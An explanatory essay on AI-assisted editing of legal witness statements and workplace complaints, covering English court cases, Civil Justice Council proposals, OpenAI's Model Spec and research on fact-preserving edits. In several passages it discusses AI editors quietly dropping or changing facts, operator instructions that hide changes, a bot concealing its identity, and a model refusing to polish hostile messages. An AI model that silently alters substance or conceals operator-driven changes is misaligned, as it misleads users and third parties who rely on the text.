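Under the general rule for civil courts in England and Wales, a trial statement must be in the witness's own words if practicable. Practice Direction 57AC adds detailed rules for most trial statements signed since 6 April 2021 in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial and property disputes.

The witness must sign a confirmation that the statement contains "only my personal knowledge and recollection, in my own words". They also confirm that they have said honestly how well they remember the important points, and that nobody encouraged them to include anything that isn't their own account. A lawyer who helped prepare the statement also signs a certificate.

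The rules treat memory as "fluid and malleable" and able to change without the person noticing. They therefore call for as few drafts as practicable, because repeatedly returning to a draft "may corrupt rather than improve recollection". This guidance predates ChatGPT and concerns drafts in general, but it also applies to someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot to polish a statement.

Lawyers may still write the statement, but they should interview the witness with open questions, keep a full record, and include nothing that goes beyond that record. If something is missing, they should ask the witness to explain it in their own words instead of proposing text for them to approve. An editing assistant, by contrast, gives the user finished text to accept or reject.

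A court can strike out all or part of a statement that breaks the rules. It can also order a new draft, make the party pay costs, or have the witness give their account aloud.

### ChatGPT in a burial dispute

Michael Godwin, a retired lift engineer, died in Leeds in November 2025, a month before his 96th birthday. His son William wanted to cremate him, but another son, Jason, wanted to bury him at Hargeville, west of Paris, as a 2003 will had asked. Neither son had a lawyer. Judge Klein of the High Court heard the case over two days in April and gave judgment in *William Quentin Godwin v Jason Peter Godwin* (2026).

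Another judge had ordered both sides to follow Practice Direction 57AC. Jason's former wife, Lucie Godwin, gave evidence for him. She and Jason disclosed in their statements that they had received limited help with grammar, spelling and presentation from a "digital assistant", which was ChatGPT. They said they had each written a first draft and uploaded it, and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged a single word.

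That is hard to reconcile with help on grammar, because most corrections change a word, but it could be true if the drafts contained almost no mistakes. Judge Klein had other reasons for doubt. Both were sophisticated and could have used the spelling and grammar checker in their word processors, and the earlier order had already explained how to structure a statement. The judge also found "digital assistant" an unusual phrase for an AI tool in spoken English, and Jason couldn't satisfactorily explain why he had chosen it. ChatGPT might have supplied the phrase, or Jason might have been trying to hide what he had used. Nobody had given the judge the first drafts either.

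Judge Klein therefore could not be sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words, and treated their evidence cautiously. The judge already doubted Jason's evidence because a recorded phone call showed him making unfounded claims about William to their frail and confused father. The judge gave no reason other than the editing for being cautious about Lucie Godwin's evidence, and did not point to any fact that ChatGPT had altered.

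The phrase is weak evidence, because people often write more formally than they speak, and someone nervous about admitting to AI use might well choose a mild term for it. The missing drafts matter more, because only the witnesses could have provided them.

The judge was harder on two documents that had nothing to do with AI.

| Evidence | Problem | How the judge treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by Jason and Lucie Godwin | They had used ChatGPT and didn't produce their first drafts | With caution |
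| A letter Michael Godwin signed four weeks before he died | The judge was sure that William had composed it alone | No weight |
| A statement by Natalie Jones, a family friend | She didn't come to court for questioning, and her statement lacked the required confirmations | No weight |

William first said he was only present when the letter was written, then that he had typed it at his father's dictation and suggested a few phrases. Judge Klein rejected both accounts. The judge had a transcript of Michael Godwin talking in hospital six days before he signed, and concluded that a man who spoke that way could not have composed such a complex letter. A first draft could have allowed the same comparison between Jason and Lucie's polished texts and the way they actually expressed themselves.

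According to Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin*, the judge appointed William to deal with the body and directed him to bury it in England. The doubts about ChatGPT may not have affected this decision. The best evidence that Michael Godwin wanted a French burial was his own will and a captioned picture of the church found among his papers. But Jason and Lucie also said he had told them many times that he wanted this, and a court has little evidence of remembered conversations except the witness's words.

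### A complainant who prepared with a chatbot

The Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026) concerns a different use of AI, in a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court. The complainant was the only prosecution witness. During cross-examination, the defence challenged the complainant's account of where they had been at a particular time that evening. The complainant searched their cloud storage at home and returned the next day with screenshots. The defence then asked to see everything on the phone, and the trial judge ordered a full download.

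The download contained two documents with a summary of what the complainant remembered, followed by 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask and suggested answers. The complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court.

English law allows people to explain to a witness how a trial works, but forbids coaching the witness on their evidence. Coaching may lead an honest witness to shift the emphasis of their account without realising it, and it teaches a dishonest one which answers work. In one case, the trial judge ruled that documents were evidence of coaching, whether or not AI had produced them, and he stopped the case because he could see no remedy.

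On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a retrial. It accepted that the documents mattered, but thought a jury could read them and decide how far they had influenced the complainant. The complainant's main account was a police interview, apparently recorded years before they used the chatbot, and there were also text messages they had sent to friends at the time. That left only the answers in cross-examination open to doubt. The court added that human coaching usually happens in private, whereas here everything the AI had suggested was in writing, although the court didn't know what the complainant had typed to get those suggestions.

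The court did not exclude the evidence. It warned that in an extreme case a judge might have to consider doing so, and said that all witnesses "should be firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare. It also warned about disclosure, the material each side has to show the other. If a complainant in a sexual offence case uses a chatbot, the defence may have grounds to look much further into their phone and online activity. The judges were concerned about how intrusive the download in this case had been, even though it produced highly relevant documents.

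The law firm Dechert concludes from the case that witnesses in civil as well as criminal proceedings should not use AI to prepare spoken or written evidence. The judgment doesn't go quite that far, and nobody in the case had used AI to edit a statement. But its reasoning also applies to editing, because the trial could continue only thanks to an account the complainant had given before any AI was involved, whereas Jason and Lucie Godwin had no similar account to show.

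*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes a third case, *R v Gibson*. A police officer uploaded the transcript of a victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked it to draft a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected someone. The officer told Copilot that the goal was "to achieve the highest sentence and the most tear-jerking" result, and asked for a statement that would put the offence in the higher harm category for sentencing. The prosecution relied on the statement at the sentencing hearing, and the offender received 44 months.

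The inflation in *Gibson* was deliberate, so the case is weak evidence of what a model does when someone asks it to fix commas. It does show why a court can't judge a statement only by whether it is based on something the person said. The statement drew on the victim's interview, but the officer chose what to emphasise and how strongly.

### The proposed declaration

In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, published an initial proposal for a rule in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. It proposed that when a lawyer helps prepare a trial witness statement, the statement should include a declaration that nobody used AI to generate its content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence".

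The proposal exempted spelling and grammar correction, transcription, accessibility software and formatting, which it called administrative uses. For statements used before trial, such as one supporting a request to the judge, the council thought it might be enough for a named lawyer to take responsibility. It took the same view of documents in which lawyers set out or argue a claim, because those are the lawyers' words and professional rules already forbid lawyers to mislead the court.

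The council's working group reported on the responses in the summer. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*, respondents largely agreed that lawyers' own documents needed no new rule but were divided about witness statements. Some feared that AI could reshape or embellish evidence "in ways that may not be immediately apparent". The group replied that many of these worries were not new, and that it still had to consider whether existing safeguards such as cross-examination were enough.

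It decided they were not. The final report, published in October 2026, makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026). The table compares the report with the February proposal.

| | February proposal | October recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Trial witness statements | A declaration that nobody used AI to generate, alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase the evidence | Witnesses declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substantive content |
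| Lawyers' claims and arguments | No new declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | No general declaration |
| Expert reports | The expert explains any use of AI beyond administrative tasks and names the tools | A declaration if AI generated or influenced the content, with enough detail for others to test the evidence |
| People without a lawyer | Outside the group's remit | Still outside it, but the group wants the council to consider guidance urgently |

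The committee that writes the civil court rules would still have to turn these recommendations into a practice direction. It would also have to decide what to do about people like Jason and Lucie Godwin. The February declaration would not have applied to them, because Jason had no lawyer. Witnesses themselves would make the October declaration, so the committee could extend it to people like the Godwins, but the working group was not asked to consider people who represent themselves.

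The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, already has a rule of this kind. According to the Civil Justice Council's summary of the court's practice note, an affidavit (a sworn written statement) or witness statement must state that nobody used AI to generate its content. In exceptional cases, a party can ask for permission to use AI for a document attached to a statement. The note is also stricter about legal argument than the English recommendations, because anyone who uses AI to prepare written submissions must confirm in the text that every citation is real, accurate and relevant. Singapore's courts allow AI and don't ask for a declaration up front, but they may ask someone to declare that they followed the guidance.

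### Spelling or rephrasing?

Both English versions allow some help from AI, so a witness has to know which edits are allowed. This is difficult because a chatbot, unlike a traditional spellchecker, can correct spelling and rephrase in the same reply, as happened with some of the grammar edits in the essay experiments.

In an invented example, a witness to a disturbance outside a shop types some notes and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling and grammar.

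| The witness typed | The chatbot returned | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "He was by the enterance" | "He was by the entrance" | Nothing |
| "I seen him kick the door" | "I have seen him kick the door" | One kick that night may now sound like something he has done before |
| "Him and Lee was shouting and he threw a bottle" | "He and Lee were shouting, and Lee threw a bottle" | The chatbot has decided who threw it |
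| "It must of been about 9" | "It was about 9" | A guess from the circumstances has become a memory |
| "I was well scared" | "I was very frightened" | The fact is much the same, but the words are no longer the witness's |

The second and third sentences do contain grammatical mistakes, but correcting them can require a choice that only the witness can make. The second could also have been corrected to "I saw him kick the door", which describes a single event. The third does not make clear who "he" was, so a careful lawyer would ask the witness. The fourth sentence needed only "have" in place of "of".

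Because the February proposal sorted edits by type, its exemption for grammar corrections could let through the new accusation against Lee. The proposal would have caught the rephrased fear in the last row, which does much less harm. The council's paper was also inconsistent about grammar. It listed grammar correction among the harmless uses, but later said that a lawyer who uses AI to improve the grammar of a statement under Practice Direction 57AC, or to find a better way of putting something, would appear to go beyond what the rules permit.

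The October version is based on the effect of the edit instead. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) quotes the working group as focusing on "the result of such use, not on the use itself" or the tool. This suits the examples in the table better, because changing who threw the bottle affects the substance even if the chatbot was fixing grammar. It is less clear how the wording applies to the last row. Replacing "well scared" doesn't change the substance, but the group also said the declaration is meant to ensure that people give evidence in their own words.

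"Influenced" is a vague word. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research could count as influence. For example, if a witness asks a chatbot what a witness statement should contain, and then remembers to mention the weather, it is unclear whether the chatbot has influenced the content. The new practice direction will need examples of what counts.

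A witness can't honestly declare that a chatbot did not change the substance of their statement unless they have compared the original and edited texts. Someone who reads only the edited version may sign in good faith and still be wrong.

### Is the declaration worth the trouble?

Cross-examination, the courts' usual remedy for bad evidence, works less well against errors introduced by AI editing. A lawyer can ask a witness about any sentence in the statement, but may never learn of a detail that the software removed. A witness who rereads an edited sentence such as "Lee threw a bottle" several times before trial may also come to remember the event that way and repeat it sincerely under questioning. How often this happens with AI edits is unknown, but the practice direction limits the number of drafts a lawyer prepares because of the same risk.

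Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* sets out the argument that people who write their own statements could be at a disadvantage if AI-written ones are more persuasive. The complaint experiments give this some support, because readers were slightly more willing to compensate customers after ChatGPT had edited their complaints. Judges have more training than those readers and usually hear the witness questioned, so the effect in court could be smaller.

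Lawyers drafted witness statements long before chatbots did, and a solicitor's prose can be as far from a client's speech as ChatGPT's is. Dechert says that the need to keep evidence uncontaminated drove the 2021 rules. Those rules make a lawyer keep a record of the interview, stay within it and sign a certificate, and the judge can hold that lawyer responsible. When a witness uses a chatbot alone at home, the chatbot can't sign a certificate, and whether a record survives depends on the witness.

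Enforcement is a more serious problem. The Doughty Street article questions whether software or people can reliably tell if, and how much, someone used AI on a legal document without an admission, a clear record or some obvious sign. It warns of satellite litigation, in which the parties spend time and money disputing how a document was produced without settling the case. Similarly, the Civil Justice Council thought a statement about AI use in lawyers' own documents might raise more questions for the court and add to delays.

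In *Godwin*, the judge's doubts began with Jason and Lucie Godwin's own mention of a "digital assistant" in their statements. If they hadn't mentioned it, nobody might have noticed. With a declaration, witnesses could at least no longer stay silent, and anyone who signed it falsely would have lied about something specific. But if judges treat every honest disclosure with suspicion, witnesses will have a reason to lie.

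The rule could also hurt people who need help writing. Someone with a learning difficulty may give a clearer and more accurate account with AI than without it, and may not be able to pay a lawyer to take notes. Judge Klein stressed that the two witnesses in *Godwin* were capable people with no good reason to use ChatGPT, so a court might be more sympathetic to someone who had a good reason. The February exemption for accessibility software would cover dictation or reading aloud, but probably not a chatbot that turns scattered notes into an account, which may be the help the person needs most. Practice Direction 57AC offers another method for someone without a lawyer, in which a person asks the witness questions, avoids leading ones on important points, and keeps a full record of the questions and answers.

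A better option for people with limited English is to write their statement in another language. Practice Direction 57AC allows any language the witness speaks well enough to give evidence in, and the party files the original statement with a translation. The Civil Justice Council has asked whether the rules should allow publicly available machine translation for this, provided the party names the tool. It reasoned that the other side could check the translation against the original.

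The same arrangement would work for statements edited by AI. A witness who struggles to write could file their own rough account along with the edited one, and the judge could rely on the rough account wherever the two differ. Some people would find this embarrassing, and there would be more to read in every case. But people could get help with their writing without the court having to trust the software.

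### Keeping the first draft

Keeping the original is an easy precaution, even if no rule requires it. QLS Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), an article for Australian lawyers, warns that using a chatbot to tidy a witness's account may produce a document that is no longer the witness's own. It advises lawyers to keep the first draft in case they need to show that the tool fabricated nothing. By contrast, California's law on police reports requires police to keep the AI's first draft rather than the writer's.

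A saved draft isn't conclusive, because the witness might have written it with another chatbot or typed it up later to match the final statement. A dated email to oneself or the original chat would be harder to fake, and the chat would also contain the witness's request, which the Court of Appeal did not have in *FGD*. But that case also shows the risk of keeping chats, because the other side may ask to see them and find that the witness asked for more than spelling corrections. Practice Direction 57AC doesn't change any existing right to keep preparatory documents confidential, so a witness with a lawyer should ask the lawyer before handing over drafts, and preferably before using a chatbot.

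Jason and Lucie Godwin said ChatGPT had not added, removed or moved a word. This claim was unusually easy to check, because a word processor could have compared each draft with the signed statement in seconds.

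## What an editing assistant should preserve, flag and refuse

Saving a first draft helps people find a changed fact afterwards, but it would be better if the assistant left the fact alone, or at least told the user about the change before the letter went out. One of OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave is about editing.

### OpenAI's rule for edits

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to make unrequested changes when they "transform" a text, for example by translating or reformatting it. In a chat, the model may tell the user that other changes seem warranted. If another program will use the output, or the instructions are to return only the text, the model should make the requested edit without comment.

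OpenAI illustrates this with computer code. A user asks a model to add type labels to the variables in a short program that should find the smallest number in a list. The program has a possible bug. It starts from 0, so it returns 0 for the list 3, 5, 8. In a chat, the model should add the labels, leave the bug in place and warn the user about it. It should also mention that it changed one "0" to "0.0" to fit the new labels.

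The same approach would work for a letter. Suppose an employee writes in 2026 that something happened on "Monday 3 March" and asks for a grammar check, but 3 March was a Tuesday. The assistant should keep the date as written and point out the mismatch, because changing it to "Tuesday 3 March" would be wrong if the event happened on Monday 2 March. OpenAI also tells models to watch for signs of a mistake in the user's message, such as a missing "not", and to ask before doing anything potentially costly.

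The 2025 version also says that, by default, a model shouldn't mislead users, developers or third parties, and that it should be open about its own actions, especially any that a reasonable user "might find surprising or consequential". Someone whose complaint no longer mentions a grabbed arm would surely find that consequential. If there is a lot to report, the model should summarise the main points and offer the details on request. For an edited letter, this would be a *change note*, a short list of the facts the assistant removed, added or changed.

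OpenAI also allows its models to correct or paraphrase sensitive text that the user supplies, as long as they add no new sensitive material. An assistant can therefore fix the grammar of a harassment complaint without cutting the sexual remark it quotes. In the MEZZO tests, however, Llama refused to polish some of the most hostile messages.

OpenAI has updated the Model Spec several times since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it has reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an earlier version and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. The wording of individual rules may still differ from the 2025 text.

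According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, the model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should leave the choice to them, even if it expects them to change their mind. An assistant could therefore ask whether the writer wants to keep an insult, but it shouldn't quietly tone the message down in the expectation that they will be grateful later. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that another of the five values, care, includes following relevant professional norms. That could lead a model to soften complaints if it takes "professional" to mean mild.

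These rules describe how models should behave, and actual behavior can fall short. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests OpenAI has built to check for this.

### What the rules leave open

The editing rule forbids changes that nobody asked for, but "make this professional" is a request for changes. OpenAI's 2025 text leaves unclear whether such a request covers only the tone or also the facts that make the tone harsh. A model could treat "an uncomfortable interaction took place" as the professional way to write "he grabbed my arm".

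One of OpenAI's examples comes close to this problem but doesn't address it. A user wants a resignation letter that is professional but makes clear that they are "tired of missing out on promotions". The reply that OpenAI marks as wrong offers a letter that expresses gratitude and mentions having "felt limited in advancement opportunities", which is much milder than what the user wrote. But OpenAI rejects the reply because the user had earlier talked about saving for a home, and the model should have asked about money before helping them quit.

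The exception for output without comments is also awkward. It makes sense for code, where a remark would break the program. But an "improve my text" button in a complaint form may also accept only the finished text, as might a user who types "just give me the letter". In both cases, the user would miss the warning just as the edited version is about to replace the original.

The honesty rule also leaves a gap. OpenAI describes lying by omission as withholding information that would materially change "the user's understanding of the truth". The employee who asks for an edit already knows about the grabbed arm, but the HR officer who reads the letter might be misled. The rule does forbid misleading third parties in general, but it is a default that a user or developer can switch off with an explicit instruction.

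Instructions from an operator, whom OpenAI calls the developer, are harder still. OpenAI ranks them above the user's. In one example, an operator has told a model acting as a maths tutor not to give away answers, and the model withholds the full solution even when a student demands it. The student can see that the answer is being withheld, but someone reading an edited text may not see how an operator's instructions influenced it.

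If a company puts an assistant in its complaint form with the instruction "keep complaints constructive and do not name staff", an employee who names Dan Reeve and asks for better grammar may get back a letter without Reeve's name. By default the assistant should be open about this, but the operator can tell it not to be. OpenAI gives the example of Fred, a bot built on GPT-4 that claims not to know what it is because the operator asked it to.

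The campaign that reversed Rachel Antell's letter raises the same issue in politics. OpenAI notes in the 2025 text that its separate usage policies forbid political campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages in bulk. But those policies govern what customers may do with the models, and outsiders don't know which model that campaign used.

A reasonable rule would let operators limit what an assistant does, provided the user can see the limit. A hospital may have good reason to keep names off a form it shares widely. The assistant could then write "the day nurse" and tell the user that the form doesn't accept names. A campaign could have its assistant refuse to write letters against its position. Neither operator should be able to hide a substantive change in a text that will carry the user's name, because the user will have to answer for it.

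### Making the smallest edit

The safest general rule is to make the smallest edit that meets the request. For a consequential document, that means keeping who acted, what they did, when they did it, anything the writer quotes, and hedges such as "I think". Asked to make the stockroom complaint professional, an assistant following this rule might return:

> On 3 March at about 4 pm, my supervisor, Dan Reeve, grabbed my arm in the stockroom and said I would lose my shifts if I told anyone. I told HR on 5 March and have had no reply. I think Priya saw it.

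Only a comma and the remark about the missing reply have changed. Some users will be disappointed by so few edits, especially as people in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues usually preferred the AI's version to their own. The assistant can explain that the complaint was already clear and that plain words such as "grabbed" are normal in a professional report.

One reason to give the assistant a fixed list of details to keep is that a model can't reliably identify which facts are material, and people often can't either. The time of 4 pm looks trivial until someone checks the rota and finds that Reeve went home at 3. With a list, the assistant doesn't have to predict what an investigator will need, though the letter will be longer and include some useless details. If a detail seems irrelevant or private, such as a colleague's illness, the assistant can suggest a cut and let the writer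 decide.

Sometimes the assistant can't meet the request without losing a fact. Making a threat sound cheerful would misreport it, so if the employee asks for a "friendly, positive" complaint, the assistant can write a friendly opening and ending and leave the threat as it is. It can then ask whether the employee wants anything left out. OpenAI similarly recommends in its 2025 text that the model should usually attempt the task and ask its question at the same time, so that the user doesn't have to wait, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious.

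A length limit creates a similar problem. If a form accepts only 100 characters, the assistant has to cut something, and it should list what it cut. The employee may prefer to attach the full account, or to drop the time of day and keep Priya's name.

### Telling the user what changed

An assistant can report its changes in several ways, and each has a different weakness.

| Method | What the user sees | Main weakness |
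|---|---|---|
| Change note | A sentence such as "I left out the date you told HR" | The model may not notice what it dropped |
| Tracked changes | Every added and deleted word, marked in the text | After a full rewrite, nearly everything is marked |
| Separate suggestions | Proposed changes to accept or reject one at a time | Many small decisions, which users may stop reading |

A change note is the quickest to read, but the model that lost the fact also writes the note, and the tests on clinical notes give reason to doubt that it will detect the loss. An editing assistant could be more likely to catch it with the method that worked in those tests, which was to list the important facts and then look for each one. An unreliable note may be worse than none, because someone who reads "I only fixed the grammar" has less reason to check.

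An ordinary program can produce tracked changes by comparing the two texts word by word, so they don't depend on the model listing its own edits accurately and completely. They work well after a light edit, but after a heavy one the important changes are hard to spot, because a deleted "not" is marked the same way as a deleted "very". ChatGPT's canvas offered this kind of comparison until OpenAI dropped canvas from its newer models in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

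Users can start to ignore any of these methods. OpenAI warns in its 2025 text that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of approving everything. In Röttger and colleagues' study, a warning about AI's effect on political opinions made no reliable difference to how people edited.

That warning was general, though. "AI can make mistakes" gives the user nothing specific to check, while "I removed the date you told HR" takes a few seconds to verify. An assistant that makes small edits would also need to send such notes less often, so users would be less likely to tire of them. A sensible design would therefore mark every change in the text but add a note only for lost or altered facts.

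### Training a model to suggest edits one by one

Separate suggestions have an advantage over the other methods because they leave the original in place until the user accepts a change. But this only works if each suggestion makes sense without the others, and the scattered edits that models make often don't.

Ziegenbein and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid this. The task was to make arguments from online discussions more appropriate when they were abusive, overly emotional, closed to discussion or hard to follow. For each argument, the model proposed a set of edits, each consisting of a passage and its replacement. Software then checked every edit for three things:

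- **Similarity.** The edited sentence had to stay close in meaning to the original, as measured with embeddings.
- **Fluency.** The edit, applied alone, must not damage the grammar.
- **Pattern.** The sequence of kept, deleted and added words had to look like something a human editor would do. The researchers based this on a collection of about 173,000 human edits to encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and news.

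An edit counted as human-like only if it passed all three checks. The model's reward for a set of edits was

reward = α × appropriateness + (1 − α) × share of edits that are human-like,

where α sets the balance between the two goals. To measure appropriateness, the software applied only the edits that had passed and then scored the resulting argument. The model therefore couldn't earn that part of the reward with edits that failed the checks, however polite they made the argument.

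The table shows some of the results on 225 arguments that the model hadn't trained on.

| Model | Edits that passed all three checks | Arguments that became appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 54% | 40% |
| Llama trained with the full reward | 67% | 42% |
| Llama trained without the similarity check | 51% | 67% |
| Llama trained for appropriateness alone | 32% | 90% |
| GPT-5 with the same prompt | 62% | 62% |

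The training made the edits more human-like but barely affected how many arguments became appropriate. The model made far more arguments appropriate when the researchers dropped the similarity check, and nearly all of them when only appropriateness counted. Keeping the meaning therefore meant that fewer arguments became appropriate. The same trade-off probably applies to complaints, where the easiest way to make a harsh letter sound acceptable is to remove the harsh parts.

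Ziegenbein and colleagues made up for much of this loss by running their model on its own output 11 times, which raised the share of appropriate arguments to about 66%. Each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed, but the meaning drifted, and the whole argument's measured similarity to the original fell from 0.74 to about 0.50. A user could approve every suggestion and still end up with a different argument. An editing tool that works in rounds should therefore compare each new version with the user's first text as well as with the previous version.

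Three native English speakers rated 200 of the suggested edits from three models. The trained model's edits scored 4.41 out of 5 for similarity, up from 4.29 before training, but this gain was not statistically significant, while the gain in fluency was. The raters also compared whole arguments for overall quality and ranked the version after 11 rounds first 82% of the time. This is further evidence that readers can prefer a text that has drifted from what its author wrote.

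The raters judged finished edits, and the study did not test whether writers accept the right suggestions and reject the wrong ones. The similarity check also uses embeddings, which barely change when an edit drops a "perhaps". A tool for complaints would need a separate check for names, dates and hedges. Ziegenbein and colleagues worry about "tone policing", since such a tool could suppress passionate or culturally specific ways of speaking. They recommend that a person review every suggestion.

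### When people soften their own complaint

Keeping every fact can't be an absolute rule, because people are entitled to decide what to say about their own lives. The employee in the stockroom case may be afraid of Reeve, or may want a meeting before deciding whether to make an accusation. Suppose they ask the assistant to leave out the arm and the threat and simply request a talk. It should do so and say once what the new version lacks:

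> "I would like to talk to someone about an incident with my supervisor, Dan Reeve, in the stockroom on 3 March at about 4 pm. I told HR on 5 March and nobody replied. I think Priya saw it."
>
> This leaves out that he grabbed your arm and said you would lose your shifts if you told anyone. Without these details, HR may not realise how serious the incident was, and you may later need to show that you reported them. You may want to keep your original text in case you decide to add them.

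The assistant should point out the omission once, because the employee could lose legal protection as a result. Repeating the warning with each revision would be patronising and could push someone into an accusation before they are ready.

This depends on the employee knowing what they are giving up, which is clear if they ask to cut the mentions of the arm and the threat, but not if they only ask to "sound professional".

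Replacing a detail is also different from leaving it out. If the employee asks for "he bumped into me by accident", the letter will describe a different event. The employee may have exaggerated in the first draft or may now be frightened, and the assistant can't tell which. It can point out that the two versions conflict and ask which one is right. This question is about what happened, so the employee doesn't have to defend their motives.

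### When a manager rewrites someone else's account

A manager who asks an assistant to "tidy up this complaint for the file and make it neutral" is editing the account of an employee who isn't in the conversation and may never see the result. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, models should assume that users have the right to use any text they provide. That assumption is sensible for a translation, but it gives no special protection to an absent author.

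The assistant can still help the manager. It should present the new text as a summary, attribute the claims to the employee and recommend keeping the original with it:

> "This is a summary of a written complaint. The employee states that on 3 March at about 4 pm, Dan Reeve grabbed their arm in the stockroom and said they would lose their shifts if they told anyone. They state that they told HR on 5 March and that nobody replied. They think Priya saw it."
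>
> I changed the complaint to the third person and attributed each claim. I suggest filing the original with this summary, adding your name as the summary's author and letting the employee check it.

This wording is fair to Reeve as well, because "the employee states" doesn't present an allegation as fact. It also keeps the complaint about HR's silence, which the manager might prefer to leave out.

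The assistant doesn't know who is typing. OpenAI acknowledges that a model running inside another company's product can't tell whether there is a separate user or what happens to its output. A manager could paste in an employee's complaint, with phrases like "my supervisor" and "I told HR", and look exactly like the employee. This hardly matters if the manager asks only for a polish, because a minimal edit keeps the facts whoever requests it. But if the manager asks to cut the detail about the arm, the assistant may assume that the employee made that decision and warn the manager instead of the employee. Only the employer can deal with that, by locking the original complaint so that nobody can overwrite it.

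### When someone wants to mislead an investigator

Now suppose the manager writes: "The investigator is coming on Monday. Take out the arm and the date they told HR, so it looks like we never knew." This time the manager has said what the cuts are for. The assistant should refuse those cuts and offer to help with an honest document:

> I can't remove those details to keep them from the investigator. I can help you write an accurate response, such as "The employee says that Dan Reeve grabbed their arm on 3 March and that they told HR on 5 March. Our records show [details from the records]. The original complaint is attached." If you disagree with the complaint, you can give your own account under your name.

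In the United States, such cuts can be a crime. A federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1519, sets a prison term of up to 20 years for knowingly falsifying or concealing a record to obstruct a federal investigation. It could apply if the manager expected the EEOC, a federal agency, to look into the case. It may not apply to a purely internal inquiry, but that is a poor reason to help, because the employee could still lose their job over the altered complaint.

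OpenAI's 2025 text would support a refusal where the cuts are illegal. Under it, models should refuse to help once a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if they would give the same help to someone else, and should look for a legitimate way to assist. In one example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model declines but offers advice on appeals and patient advocates, and OpenAI marks a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation. The text is less clear if the purpose is only to fool an employer's own investigator, because an explicit instruction can override the honesty rule when that rule stands by itself.

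OpenAI also doesn't want its models to act as whistleblowers, so the assistant wouldn't contact the investigator or the employee. It has only one side's account and could easily be wrong.

Refusals can hurt the people who need help most. Someone writing in a second language might ask an assistant to "fix this so the investigator doesn't see my mistakes", and almost certainly means the spelling. Someone else may want to cut a paragraph because it reveals a colleague's medical history or because a lawyer told them to. An assistant that refused every request containing "remove" or "investigator" would fail all of them. OpenAI advises assuming good intentions when the purpose is unclear, and never asking about a user's intent just to decide whether to refuse. The assistant should make a cut even if the user doesn't explain it, say what it removed, and refuse only if the user has made clear that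 they mean to deceive.

A dishonest manager can get around this by asking for the deletion without giving a reason, or by deleting the sentence by hand. Refusing won't stop that manager, but a dated copy of the complaint in the employee's own email account might.

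## How to test whether an edit kept the facts

A person can check whether an edit kept the facts in a letter by reading both versions side by side. But a company that wants to compare two models, or screen thousands of edited letters a day, needs a measure that software can apply. Common measures can miss the changes that matter most in a complaint.

### Shared words

A simple measure of word overlap divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in the two texts combined. "He grabbed my arm" and "He never grabbed my arm" share four words out of five, a score of 0.8. "He seized me by the arm" reports the same act as the first sentence but shares only two words out of eight with it, a score of 0.25. By this measure, the denial is much closer to the original than the paraphrase.

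*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) explains why this is common. People usually reverse a statement by adding or swapping a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they restate it. In Frias's test sentences, reversals scored about 0.72 for overlap with the original, and faithful rewrites scored about 0.06.

Comparing the original and edited text word by word is a good way to find text that an edit has deleted, and ordinary software can do it instantly. But the comparison doesn't show whether a replacement means the same thing.

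### Similar topic, different fact

Embeddings can still give more weight to wording than to facts, although in theory they should do better because they can recognise that "seized" is close to "grabbed". Several of the studies of essays and stories used them to estimate changes in meaning. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, gave a small embedding model 8,327 sets of three texts: an original, a faithful rewrite, and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium". The model rated the near-copy as closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The faithful rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which made the task harder. But even after Adeola trained the model to rank the faithful rewrite first, it did so only 29% of the time.

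Negation can even raise a similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a score of 0.96 for two sentences, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Negating one of the sentences raised the score to 0.98.

Frias audited a working AI system that used embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The check approved any rewrite that scored at least 0.60. Frias tried 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and the check approved all of them, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A stricter cutoff would barely have helped, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99 and the harmful ones between 0.83 and almost 1. The check was worst at detecting changed quantities and "must" weakened to "should", both of which could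 be serious in a safety report.

This was a small test of one system. Frias also found that the best embedding models distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same proportion of words with the original. So embeddings contain some information about reversals, but a single cutoff is a poor way to use it.

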